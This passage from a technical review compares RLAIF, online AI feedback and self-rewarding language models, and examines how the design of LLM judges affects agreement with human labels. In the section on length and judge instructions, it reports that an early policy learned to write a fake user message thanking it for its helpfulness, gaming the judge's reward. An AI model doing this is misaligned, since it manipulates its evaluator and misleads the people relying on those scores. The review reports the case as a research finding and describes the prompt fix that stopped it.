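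The difference in cost was much clearer. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost \$0.06 and a human one \$0.67. The AI estimate covered two queries of about 830 tokens each plus a short explanation, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, although the judge was PaLM 2. The human estimate covered 304 words of text at Google Cloud's labelling rate of about \$0.11 per 50 words. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about \$5,500 with AI and \$62,000 with people. Neither total includes the cost of setting up the system or training the labellers.

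### Using the judge's score as the reward

A judge much larger than the policy could pass on abilities that the policy lacks. To see whether RLAIF depended on this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the judge, the same size as the policy. The small judge had a strong position bias and agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Evaluators still preferred its policy to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07), and after length correction both figures were 59%. Guo and colleagues later varied the judge's size in OAIF as well.

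The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, slightly more than the labels themselves did, although the two tests used different pairs. Training may have averaged out some of the judge's random mistakes.

But a reward model can go stale as the policy changes, so Lee and colleagues also introduced direct RLAIF, which does without one. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer and grades it from 1 to 10. The reward is based on the average of the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one:

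$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives a 20% probability to a grade of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The team then rescaled scores to between −1 and 1, so this reward would be about 0.36 if the rescaling was linear. Because the judge must assess every answer the policy writes, they used the small PaLM 2 XS to limit computation. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge labels each pair once, before reinforcement learning, which makes a large judge more practical.

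On summaries, direct RLAIF beat SFT 74% of the time, or 65% after length correction. Evaluators preferred it to ordinary RLAIF with the same small judge 60% of the time, or 56% after correction. Lee et al. suggested that direct RLAIF did better because it didn't lose information in training a reward model or rely on one that became stale. But it also used scores instead of choices as feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. He et al. later described DAR as working within a similar framework.

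For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. After training on its own scores, the model beat its original version 66% of the time, so a model can improve by learning from its own judgements, at least in this setting.

### The objection from stronger critics

Even if AI labels match human ones, a strong model may be better used to write answers for a weaker model to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular open projects used answers from GPT-3.5 for supervised fine-tuning but preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. They argued that most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from this mismatch, because the labels gave the policy its first access to GPT-4's abilities. The policy could have acquired those abilities more simply by imitating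 GPT-4's answers.

To test this, they took about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with a chatbot, and trained several open models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Some learned to imitate either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the instructions. Others imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions and then trained with DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 also evaluated the finished models on 805 instructions, comparing each answer with one from an older GPT-3 model. Using the same model to label and evaluate should, if anything, have helped preference training.

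Adding AI feedback to imitation of GPT-3.5 raised win rates by more than 10 points for most base models, with Llama 7B as the main exception. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better, and adding AI feedback to those models brought little or no improvement. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

The result also held with online reinforcement learning. Starting from Mistral 7B fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO added 14.43 points and PPO added at most 3.36, about 20 points less than imitating GPT-4 did. Sharma and colleagues warned that limited compute may have reduced PPO's gain, so the gap between DPO and PPO is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

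They used a toy example to explain why imitation can work better than preference training. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, ordered by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Preference training compares the student's own answers and favours the better ones, but almost none of them are as good as the teacher's. The student improves but stays below the teacher's level, which it could reach directly through imitation.

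Another experiment compared training a policy on its own answers with training it on another model's. Mistral 7B's win rate was 71.1% with its own labelled answers and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. With standard errors of around 1.7 points, neither gap is convincing. The base model mattered far more than the source of the answers. All the answers were generated before DPO training, so the experiment did not test online feedback.

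A weak starting model may affect some of Lee and colleagues' results, but their comparison of RLAIF with RLHF is still valid because both policies started from the same SFT model. A weak SFT model would leave room for either kind of label to help, but it wouldn't by itself make the two equally useful. The comparison doesn't show that any AI judge can match people, because a more capable judge may still have produced better labels than a weaker one would.

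The gains over SFT are more open to doubt. For summarization, the SFT model was trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to these human-written ones 79% of the time. The starting data was therefore weak, as Sharma and colleagues would expect in cases where AI feedback works well. The comparison lacked a control in which PaLM 2 XS was trained to imitate summaries from PaLM 2 L. If such a model had matched the RLAIF policy, preference training would have been an unnecessary expense.

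The objection applies less easily to the helpfulness experiment with direct RLAIF, because the starting policy was itself the judge and no stronger critic was involved. Human evaluators chose the winner, so the policy didn't win merely by learning an AI judge's preferences. But the experiment used one model on one task, and a 66% win rate over the starting policy doesn't show that the trained policy would beat a model trained on GPT-4's answers.

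Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so human preferences can contain information that human demonstrations lack. A language model, however, has to read two full answers to compare them, which may often take more compute than writing one.

### Later tests of weaker labellers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can work without a strong model to write or judge the answers. They started from the fine-tuned model behind Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe used GPT-4o to score answers from much larger models, at a cost of about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues instead always treated an answer from a 3-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without having a judge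 read either. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks.

In a related experiment, Geng and colleagues compared preference training with imitation on a dataset in which every answer came from a model weaker than the policy. Imitating the preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. The policy can apparently learn from the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one even when neither is worth copying. This narrows the objection from Sharma and colleagues, whose tests all had a strong teacher to imitate. But the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the new policy.

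Tao and Li (2024) ran a closer successor to Google's experiment in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into two parts and trained a model with only 125 million parameters on the human labels in one part. This model then labelled the other part. They used DPO to train larger policies on its labels and compared them with policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

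A separate reward model gave the policies trained on AI labels scores similar to or higher than those of the policies trained on human labels. When GPT-4 compared the two groups on 100 prompts, the policies trained on AI labels had win rates close to 50%. For one policy with 1.3 billion parameters, labels from the small model sometimes worked better than labels from GPT-4, which was guided only by a prompt. When the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time.

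Unlike Lee and colleagues, Tao and Li trained their labeller on human preferences from the same dataset. Their result supports using AI to extend a limited supply of human labels, but it doesn't show that an AI judge can work without them. They also evaluated the policies with a reward model and GPT-4, whereas the Google study used human evaluators.

A statistical survey from April 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still cites the Google study as evidence that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. It describes RLAIF as replacing $\mathbb{P}_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, with the AI judge's probability. The model is therefore trained on the AI judge's preferences even where they differ from people's.

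## An AI judge that labels every batch

Lee and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed who labelled them. Online AI feedback (OAIF) changes the answers as well, because the judge labels pairs that the policy has just written. In human evaluations by Guo and colleagues, summaries from a policy trained with OAIF easily beat those from offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF. The comparison with offline DPO doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the offline DPO policy was also trained on far fewer labels, from a different labeller.

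### The training loop

OAIF needs a set of prompts, an SFT model to start from, a judge and a DPO-type loss. Each step of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$. If it comes from an old preference dataset, ignore the answers and labels that came with it.
2. Sample two answers from the current policy.
3. Show the judge both answers, once in each order, and read its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2".
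4. Average the two results. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and the other becomes $y_l$.
5. Update the policy on this pair and return to step 1.

The averaging is the same as in Google's earlier study, but here the policy learns only which answer won, so an average of 62.5% produces the same preference pair as an average of 99%.

Guo and colleagues tried three losses for the update: DPO, identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on the margin

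$$m = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $h_\theta$ compares an answer's probability under the policy and the reference model, as in the DPO loss.

| Loss | Formula | $\beta$ used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | 0.1 | Raises the margin, with less force as it grows |
| IPO | $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 1.0 | Pulls the margin towards 0.5, from either side |
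| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta m)$ | 0.002 | Raises the margin with constant force until it reaches 500 |

A margin of 500 is far beyond what training is likely to produce, so SLiC in effect pushed equally hard on every pair.

The policy's parameters affect the loss both through the probabilities in the formula and through the answers the policy generates for the judge to label. OAIF ignores the second effect and treats each labelled pair as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the sampling or the labelling. This makes the gradient of the loss easy to compute exactly, whereas RLHF has to estimate its gradient from samples and usually needs an extra network to reduce the noise.

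The drawback is that an update does not account for how it will change the policy's next answers. Tang and colleagues made this point about online IPO, whose loss does not directly optimise the distribution the answers come from. In their experiments, even the online policies gave the higher probability to the better of their own two answers no more often than chance. In theory, an optimal policy would rank the two correctly. The policies' answers still improved during training, because each small update changed the pairs used for the next one.

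### How old answers stop matching the policy

The answers in an offline dataset can differ from the policy's own before training begins, because another model wrote them. Guo and colleagues call this the initial distribution shift. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's answers before DPO reduces this shift. But the policy then changes with every update while the dataset stays the same, which produces a gradual shift that offline training can't correct. Sampling each pair of answers from the current policy removes both shifts.

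To check that the problem was real, they took pairs of answers written by GPT-2 Large and added answers to the same prompts from Google's PaLM 2-S. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM answers much lower probabilities than its own. This is evidence of a large initial shift between two very different models. It doesn't measure the gradual shift that occurs during training, or how much either shift harms training.

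A prompted judge also doesn't go stale the way a reward model can, because it isn't fitted to the old dataset. It can still be inaccurate on the policy's latest answers.

### Online and offline DPO

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge, on the same three tasks as Lee and colleagues. The online policy used only the prompts from each dataset, while the offline policy trained on the dataset's answers and human labels. Three human raters scored the finished policies' answers from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

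| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

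The samples were probably small. The percentages for DPO on summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, and those for SLiC match 45 wins, 17 ties and 1 loss in 63. With samples of that size, each win rate could be off by about ten points either way, but the online policies' lead is still much too large to be due to chance.

The team used Gemini Pro, another Google model, for automatic evaluation because a policy trained on PaLM 2-L's labels might have overfit to PaLM 2-L's judgments. Gemini Pro agreed with human labels on 69% to 72% of pairs, about as often as PaLM 2-L did. In Gemini Pro's evaluations, offline DPO was ahead early in training on summaries, but its win rate over the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps. The online policy kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps.

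Repeated data may explain part of that drop. At 128 pairs per step, the offline policy had trained on 448,000 pairs after 3,500 steps. If it used all 92,000 human comparisons in the OpenAI dataset, it had gone through them almost five times. The online policy trained on two new answers for each prompt, even when the prompt was repeated. The human evaluation compared the best version of each policy, so its result doesn't depend on the later collapse.

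The comparison therefore changes the labeller, the freshness of the answers and the number of distinct labelled pairs. The experiment had no offline DPO policy trained on PaLM 2-L's labels for the old answers, which would have separated the effect of the labeller from the other two. Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels for the same set of old pairs is a partial substitute. If DPO behaves as their method did, the change of labeller explains little of the online advantage on summaries and helpfulness, but possibly a good part of it on harmlessness, the one task where AI labels did better than human labels.

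### Direct judging and the reward model

Guo and colleagues also asked raters to choose the best of four summaries, each from a different policy. Online DPO won 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the other 26% were ties.

RLAIF's result is the most informative because RLAIF used the same judge and also trained its policy on fresh answers. It differed in its training algorithm and its reward model, which had learned from the judge's labels for old answers.

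To find out which of these differences mattered, the team trained another online DPO policy, using the RLAIF reward model to label the fresh pairs. This policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with direct judging, according to Gemini Pro. Those two policies used the same loss and learned from fresh answers, so most of OAIF's lead over RLAIF probably came from labelling pairs directly with the AI judge instead of with a reward model.

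Guo and colleagues attributed the result to the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changed. Its size may also have contributed. They followed the training procedure of Lee and colleagues, whose reward models were based on PaLM 2 XS, so the reward model may have been much smaller than PaLM 2-L and could have labelled less accurately from the first batch. Retraining the small reward model on PaLM 2-L's labels for recent answers would show how much of the result was due to outdated training data. The team considered such retraining possible but thought it would make training much more complicated and expensive.

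The DPO loss is probably not the main reason for the 58%. According to the 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, several comparisons have found DPO-type methods slightly behind reinforcement learning. *Humanline* (2025) also describes online DPO as closing much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. Online DPO's win over RLAIF with the same reward model goes against this pattern, and may depend on how well the team tuned each method.

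### Larger and smaller judges

One experiment in the OAIF study varied only the judge. Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on summaries with PaLM 2-XS and PaLM 2-S in place of PaLM 2-L, and had Gemini Pro compare the resulting policies with the others.

| Judge | Win rate over SFT | Over offline DPO | Over RLAIF | Over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% |
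| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

All three policies got the same number of fresh labels, but only the one trained with the largest judge beat offline DPO. So on this task, fresh labels from a weak judge were no better than old labels from people.

Human raters saw a smaller deficit, giving the policy with the XS judge an average of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO, 3.38 for RLHF and 3.95 for the policy with the L judge. The last row of the table may be somewhat inflated if Gemini Pro and PaLM 2-L, both large Google models, have similar preferences, but the policy with the L judge was also well ahead in the human ratings.

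Judge size had mattered much less in Google's RLAIF experiments, possibly because a reward model averages out some of the judge's mistakes, whereas OAIF trains the policy on each one directly. Fresh pairs may also be harder to judge. Both answers come from the same policy, and as Guo and colleagues noted, citing Anthropic's work, better answers are harder to tell apart.

They also tested a judge smaller than the policy. With PaLM 2-S as the policy and helpfulness as the task, labels from PaLM 2-XS produced a win rate of 77.36% over SFT and 59.44% over offline DPO. Labels from PaLM 2-L raised these to 92.19% and 89.26%. They suggested that a weak model can teach a stronger one because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. Sharma and colleagues object that AI feedback mainly passes on a stronger model's abilities. This could apply to the policies taught by PaLM 2-L,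 but not to the one taught by the smaller PaLM 2-XS.

Fresh labels from the smallest judge beat old human labels on helpfulness, but not on summaries. The task and the size of the policy had both changed, so the reason isn't clear. The human labels for helpfulness may have been easier to improve on, since PaLM 2-L's labels matched them less often than the human labels for summaries.

### Length and the judge's instructions

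Policies trained with OAIF wrote noticeably longer answers, which could have won them votes. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared the human quality scores within each group. Online DPO scored highest in every group, so length alone can't explain its lead. But the check doesn't give a win rate corrected for length. Correcting the 58% might change it considerably, given how much length mattered for summaries in Lee and colleagues' study.

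The team could also shorten the answers by rewriting the judge's instructions. For a "helpful and short" policy, they told the judge to choose the shorter answer when two were similar in quality. For a "helpful and very short" one, they made brevity part of the main criterion.

| Instruction to the judge | Average length | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
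| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

The SFT model scored 3.19, so the strictest instruction removed nearly all the improvement in quality. Still, each change needed only a new prompt and another training run. With RLHF, the team would have had to collect new human labels and train a new reward model first.

The team also used the judge's prompt to fix a fault they hadn't foreseen. In early runs, the policy learned to write the user's next message, in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. The team added one sentence telling the judge to count such answers as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. Someone still had to notice the problem first, just as someone had to notice that Ziegler and colleagues' summariser was copying sentences.

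Flexible instructions complicate the comparison with human labels, however. For harmlessness, the judge was told to prefer answers that were both helpful and harmless, with priority to harmlessness, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two answers. The online and offline policies were therefore learning somewhat different goals on that task, regardless of who labelled the answers and when.

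### A policy that judges itself

OAIF's judge stays the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the policy its own judge, so that the judge would change with it. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model had written the grading examples, but the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The judge therefore started with some knowledge of human preferences.

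In each round, the policy wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5, with a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. Each answer's score was the average of three gradings. The answers with the highest and lowest scores formed a pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The first model produced 3,964 pairs to train the second, which produced 6,942 pairs to train the third. The method lies between offline DPO and OAIF because each round starts with pairs from the current model but keeps them fixed as the model trains.

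| Model | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First, before DPO | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The last column shows how often the model ranked a pair of answers the same way people did. This agreement rose by three points in two rounds, although neither round included new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues thought that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

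The improvement was small compared with the effect of other changes to the judge. Before the fine-tuned model saw any grading examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, but on only 26.6% when the grading prompt was worded differently. We also can't tell from the results how much a better judge helped the third model. That would require another run in which the first model kept doing the grading.

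Answers also became more than twice as long between the first and third models, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. In a blind test with only 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models to an ordinary SFT model, by margins that grew with each model. Gains were weaker in mathematics and reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they ran only three rounds in one setting and did no safety evaluation.

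Guo and colleagues objected that a policy that judges itself can't use a larger model as its judge. Their experiments with PaLM 2 suggest that this is a disadvantage when a better judge is available.

### How much freshness contributes

Measuring the effect of freshness requires online and offline runs with the same source of labels, the same loss and the same starting model. Tang and colleagues came close to this in the paired runs described earlier. If anything, the offline runs had an advantage, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one fixed configuration online. The online policies still performed better, by a wider margin on summaries and helpfulness than on harmlessness and general chat.

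Their results are curves of win rate against KL divergence, so they don't give a single figure for how much freshness contributes. In further experiments, better answers in the dataset did not close the gap between offline and online training. When both answers in every pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved the SFT model only slightly. Those answers were good but very unlike what the SFT model would write. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, which suggests that closeness to the policy's own answers matters more than high quality.

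Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. Increasing policy size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap in answer quality only slowly. Online training also did better on two of three tasks when Tang and colleagues trained policies to imitate the preferred answer instead of using a loss that compares two answers. In that case, though, training on the online run's answers in random order worked about as well as training online, so a wider range of answers could explain the difference.

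*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes another explanation. An offline loss restrains the policy only on the answers in its dataset, so the restraint stops applying to what the policy writes as it moves away from those answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues instead that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, so a reward model makes better use of limited data than a policy trained on the same pairs. In its experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate, and the gap stayed about the same as the dataset grew. OAIF doesn't learn a reward model, so this second explanation doesn't directly apply to it.

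Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest numbers in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. They never updated it in the offline runs, updated it after every training step in the fully online runs, and updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the "semi-online" runs. A fixed reward model chose the best and worst answers to ordinary user prompts, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems.

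| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| New answers every 100 steps | – | 58.9% |
| New answers every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| New answers every 5 steps | 78.7% | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, online | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It did about as well as online DPO in mathematics and somewhat worse on the user prompts. This is further reason to doubt that the choice of algorithm matters as much as how fresh the training data is.

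Online DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 55.8 points and offline DPO raised it by 25.9, so fresh answers accounted for 54% of online DPO's improvement. On Math500, they accounted for 5.0 of 11.3 points, or 44%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about half of the improvement in these experiments came from fresh answers.

The study by Lanchantin and colleagues is at best a rough guide to OAIF. It tested only one starting model, with GPT-4 as the AlpacaEval judge. The user-prompt runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the data, so the offline policy trained on the same pairs repeatedly. That would make fresh answers look more valuable. On the other hand, the offline answers came from the starting model itself, which removes the initial shift and leaves only the gradual one. In the OAIF experiments, other models had written the old answers, so fresh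 answers could have helped more.

The share also depends on the judge, as the contrast between PaLM 2-XS and PaLM 2-L on summaries showed, because fresh answers are useful only if the judge can tell which is better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared online and offline training of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using the same weak model as labeller for both. It concluded that online training with such a labeller may work less well unless the labeller is updated to keep up with the policy.

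### How often the judge must be consulted

OAIF needs labels from the judge at every step, so training has to wait for them. The semi-online results suggest that labels are not needed this often. Generating new answers every ten steps worked nearly as well as generating them at every step, and in mathematics even every 100 steps was enough. Tang and colleagues similarly found that light shuffling did no harm. For user prompts, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable with their settings, since the policy would have gone through all its prompts about three times between updates.

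With less frequent updates, many machines can write and label answers in parallel while training continues, but the number of judge queries stays the same if every training pair still needs its own label. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that needs fewer new labels, in which the current policy writes one batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and the researchers mix the labelled pairs with existing data.

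Another way to use fewer labels would be to send the judge only the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests this in a loop much like OAIF, using one language model to label the pairs and another to evaluate the policy. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picks two for the judge to compare. The experiments vary only the judge and the selection rule, keeping the prompts, starting policy and labelling budget fixed. Choosing pairs at random proved a strong baseline.

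## Scores or choices: which agrees better with human labels

OAIF has its judge choose between two answers. The same judge could instead score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score would be preferred. In the DAR paper, He and colleagues compared the two methods and found that scores matched human labels more often than choices did for every judge they tried. Other work supports that result for small judges but not for a strong one, and parts of the DAR test put choices at a disadvantage.

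They took 1,000 labelled pairs from each of three test sets: the Reddit summaries and the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Google's researchers had also used. Nine of their ten judges were open models with between 7 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the tenth was a 2023 version of GPT-4. For a score, the judge read a definition of quality, the prompt and one answer, then wrote a number from 1 to 10. For a choice, it read both answers and wrote 1 or 2. The team ran every choice in both orders and averaged the two agreement rates. Half of the judges give a fair picture of the results:

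| Judge | Summaries (score / choice) | Helpfulness (score / choice) | Harmlessness (score / choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.32% / 65.74% | 72.10% / 66.42% | 61.86% / 61.40% |
| Qwen2-72B | 74.97% / 71.35% | 73.25% / 71.15% | 73.89% / 67.19% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 75.86% / 67.76% | 72.35% / 68.59% | 72.13% / 51.22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.32% / 72.76% | 74.34% / 68.14% | 81.58% / 60.25% |
| GPT-4 | 76.12% / 72.91% | 73.81% / 73.67% | 79.08% / 55.64% |

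Scores agreed with human labels more often than choices did in all 28 comparisons. Two other comparisons, both on harmlessness, were excluded because two Llama-3 judges produced too many unusable judgements. The average lead was 5.8 points on summaries, 3.5 on helpfulness and 11.3 on harmlessness. With 1,000 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so a lead as small as GPT-4's 0.14 points on helpfulness could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why scores led in all 28 comparisons.

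He and colleagues also reported that using a larger judge improves agreement with human labels more for scores than for choices. Their figures show this in 8 of the 11 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The exceptions include helpfulness, where the larger Qwen2 and Llama-3 judges improved more when choosing than when scoring.

### A contradictory question about harm

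The largest leads were on harmlessness, and the prompt's wording may explain much of them. The choice prompt asks which answer is more harmful but ends with "Preferred Response=", so a judge may name the worse answer, as the instruction asks, or the better one, as the last line suggests. If a judge does each about half the time, its agreement with people will be close to 50% even if it always recognises the more harmful answer.

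That would fit GPT-4's result. It agreed with people on 79.08% of pairs when it graded the harmfulness of each answer, with a prompt that has no such contradiction, but on only 55.64% when it had to choose between answers. The older PaLM 2-L reached 69.8% by choice in the OAIF study, with a prompt that asked for the better answer. The harmlessness results are therefore weak evidence about scores and choices in general. On the other two tasks together, scores lead by an average of 4.7 points.

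### Position bias

He et al. reported that the choices of the eight smaller open judges also depended on which answer came first. The figures below average these judges' results for each task, but include only six judges for harmlessness.

| Task | Agreement when the human-preferred answer came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 56.9% | 76.2% |
| Helpfulness | 65.7% | 70.0% |
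| Harmlessness | 67.5% | 59.0% |
| All three | 63.03% | 69.30% |

A judge with no position bias would agree with people equally often in both columns. The most extreme case was the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on summaries, which agreed with people 27.53% of the time when their preferred summary came first and 93.80% when it came second.

The reversal on harmlessness probably comes from the same prompt. A judge that follows the prompt names the answer it considers more harmful, so a tendency to name the second answer counts against that answer and raises agreement when the human-preferred answer comes first. Five of the six judges, all but Mistral-7B, fit this explanation. They include Qwen2-7B, which leaned towards naming the first answer on all three tasks.

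He and colleagues blamed the length of the choice prompt, which contains two answers instead of one. They suggested that judges struggle with long text and favour the answer closest to the closing instruction. But summaries showed the largest effect, even though they are only a sentence or two long, so their choice prompt is hardly longer than their score prompt. A likelier reason is that many pairs of summaries are close in quality. When a judge sees little difference between two answers, even a mild preference for one position can decide the choice.

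### Two verdicts or one average

When He and colleagues combined the two orders, they lost information because they treated each order as a separate test with a right or wrong result. OAIF instead averages the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner.

Suppose a judge gives the human-preferred answer a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.45 in the other. The first method gives 50% agreement, because the judge is right in only one order. The second method averages the two probabilities to 0.675, which is above 0.5, so the judge counts as right.

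Such conflicts were common among the DAR judges. The Llama judge's agreement on summaries differed by 66 points between the two orders, so it must have chosen the second answer both times on at least 66% of the pairs. Each of those pairs counted as half right, no matter how far apart the probabilities were.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They used two collections of answer pairs with known preferences. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. MT-Bench has six models' answers to conversational questions, and they kept the 1,132 pairs on which all the human judges agreed.

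Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B each pair of answers in both orders and let it choose either answer or declare a tie. When they took a verdict from each order and counted conflicting verdicts as half right, it scored 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. When they combined the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict, it scored 73.1% and 78.1%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose between only two options, and averaging its probabilities added at most one point.

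The choice figures from He and colleagues therefore probably understate how well their more biased judges would agree with human labels using OAIF's method. GPT-4's figures may be understated by much less.

### How to count tied scores

A judge that grades answers with whole numbers will often give both answers in a pair the same grade. He et al. analyse tied pairs separately, so ties did occur, but they don't say how they counted them. The way ties are counted can affect agreement with human labels more than whether the judge scores each answer or chooses between them.

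In an invented example, a judge scores 1,000 pairs of responses. It gives both responses the same score in 250 pairs and agrees with people on 560 of the other 750.

| Treatment of the 250 ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 56.0% |
| Count them as half right | 68.5% |
| Leave them out | 74.7% |
| Count them as right | 81.0% |

If the same judge agreed with people on 71% of pairs when asked to choose, the first two rules would favour choices and the last two would favour scores. Counting ties as half right is the fairest rule, because a judge that must choose has to guess when it sees no difference, and those guesses count towards its total. Leaving ties out removes the hardest pairs from the scoring test but not from the choice test.

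How many ties would it take to erase the reported leads? If $a$ is the agreement on untied pairs and $t$ is the share of ties, counting ties as half right gives

$$a(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}t = a - t\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If He and colleagues left out ties, a tie rate of 14.5% of pairs would erase Qwen2-72B's lead on summaries, and 9% would erase its lead on helpfulness. For GPT-4 on summaries, the rate is 12%. For the average of all ten judges, it is about 25% on summaries and 16% on helpfulness.

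Tie rates of that size are realistic. Wang and colleagues had language models score RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 and took the most likely number as the score. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%.

If He and colleagues counted ties as half right, the leads they report need no correction. If they counted ties as wrong, the true leads are larger. The second possibility is unlikely for the best judges. Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people on 81.58% of harmlessness pairs, so if 15% of pairs were ties counted as wrong, it would have had to agree with people on 96% of the rest.

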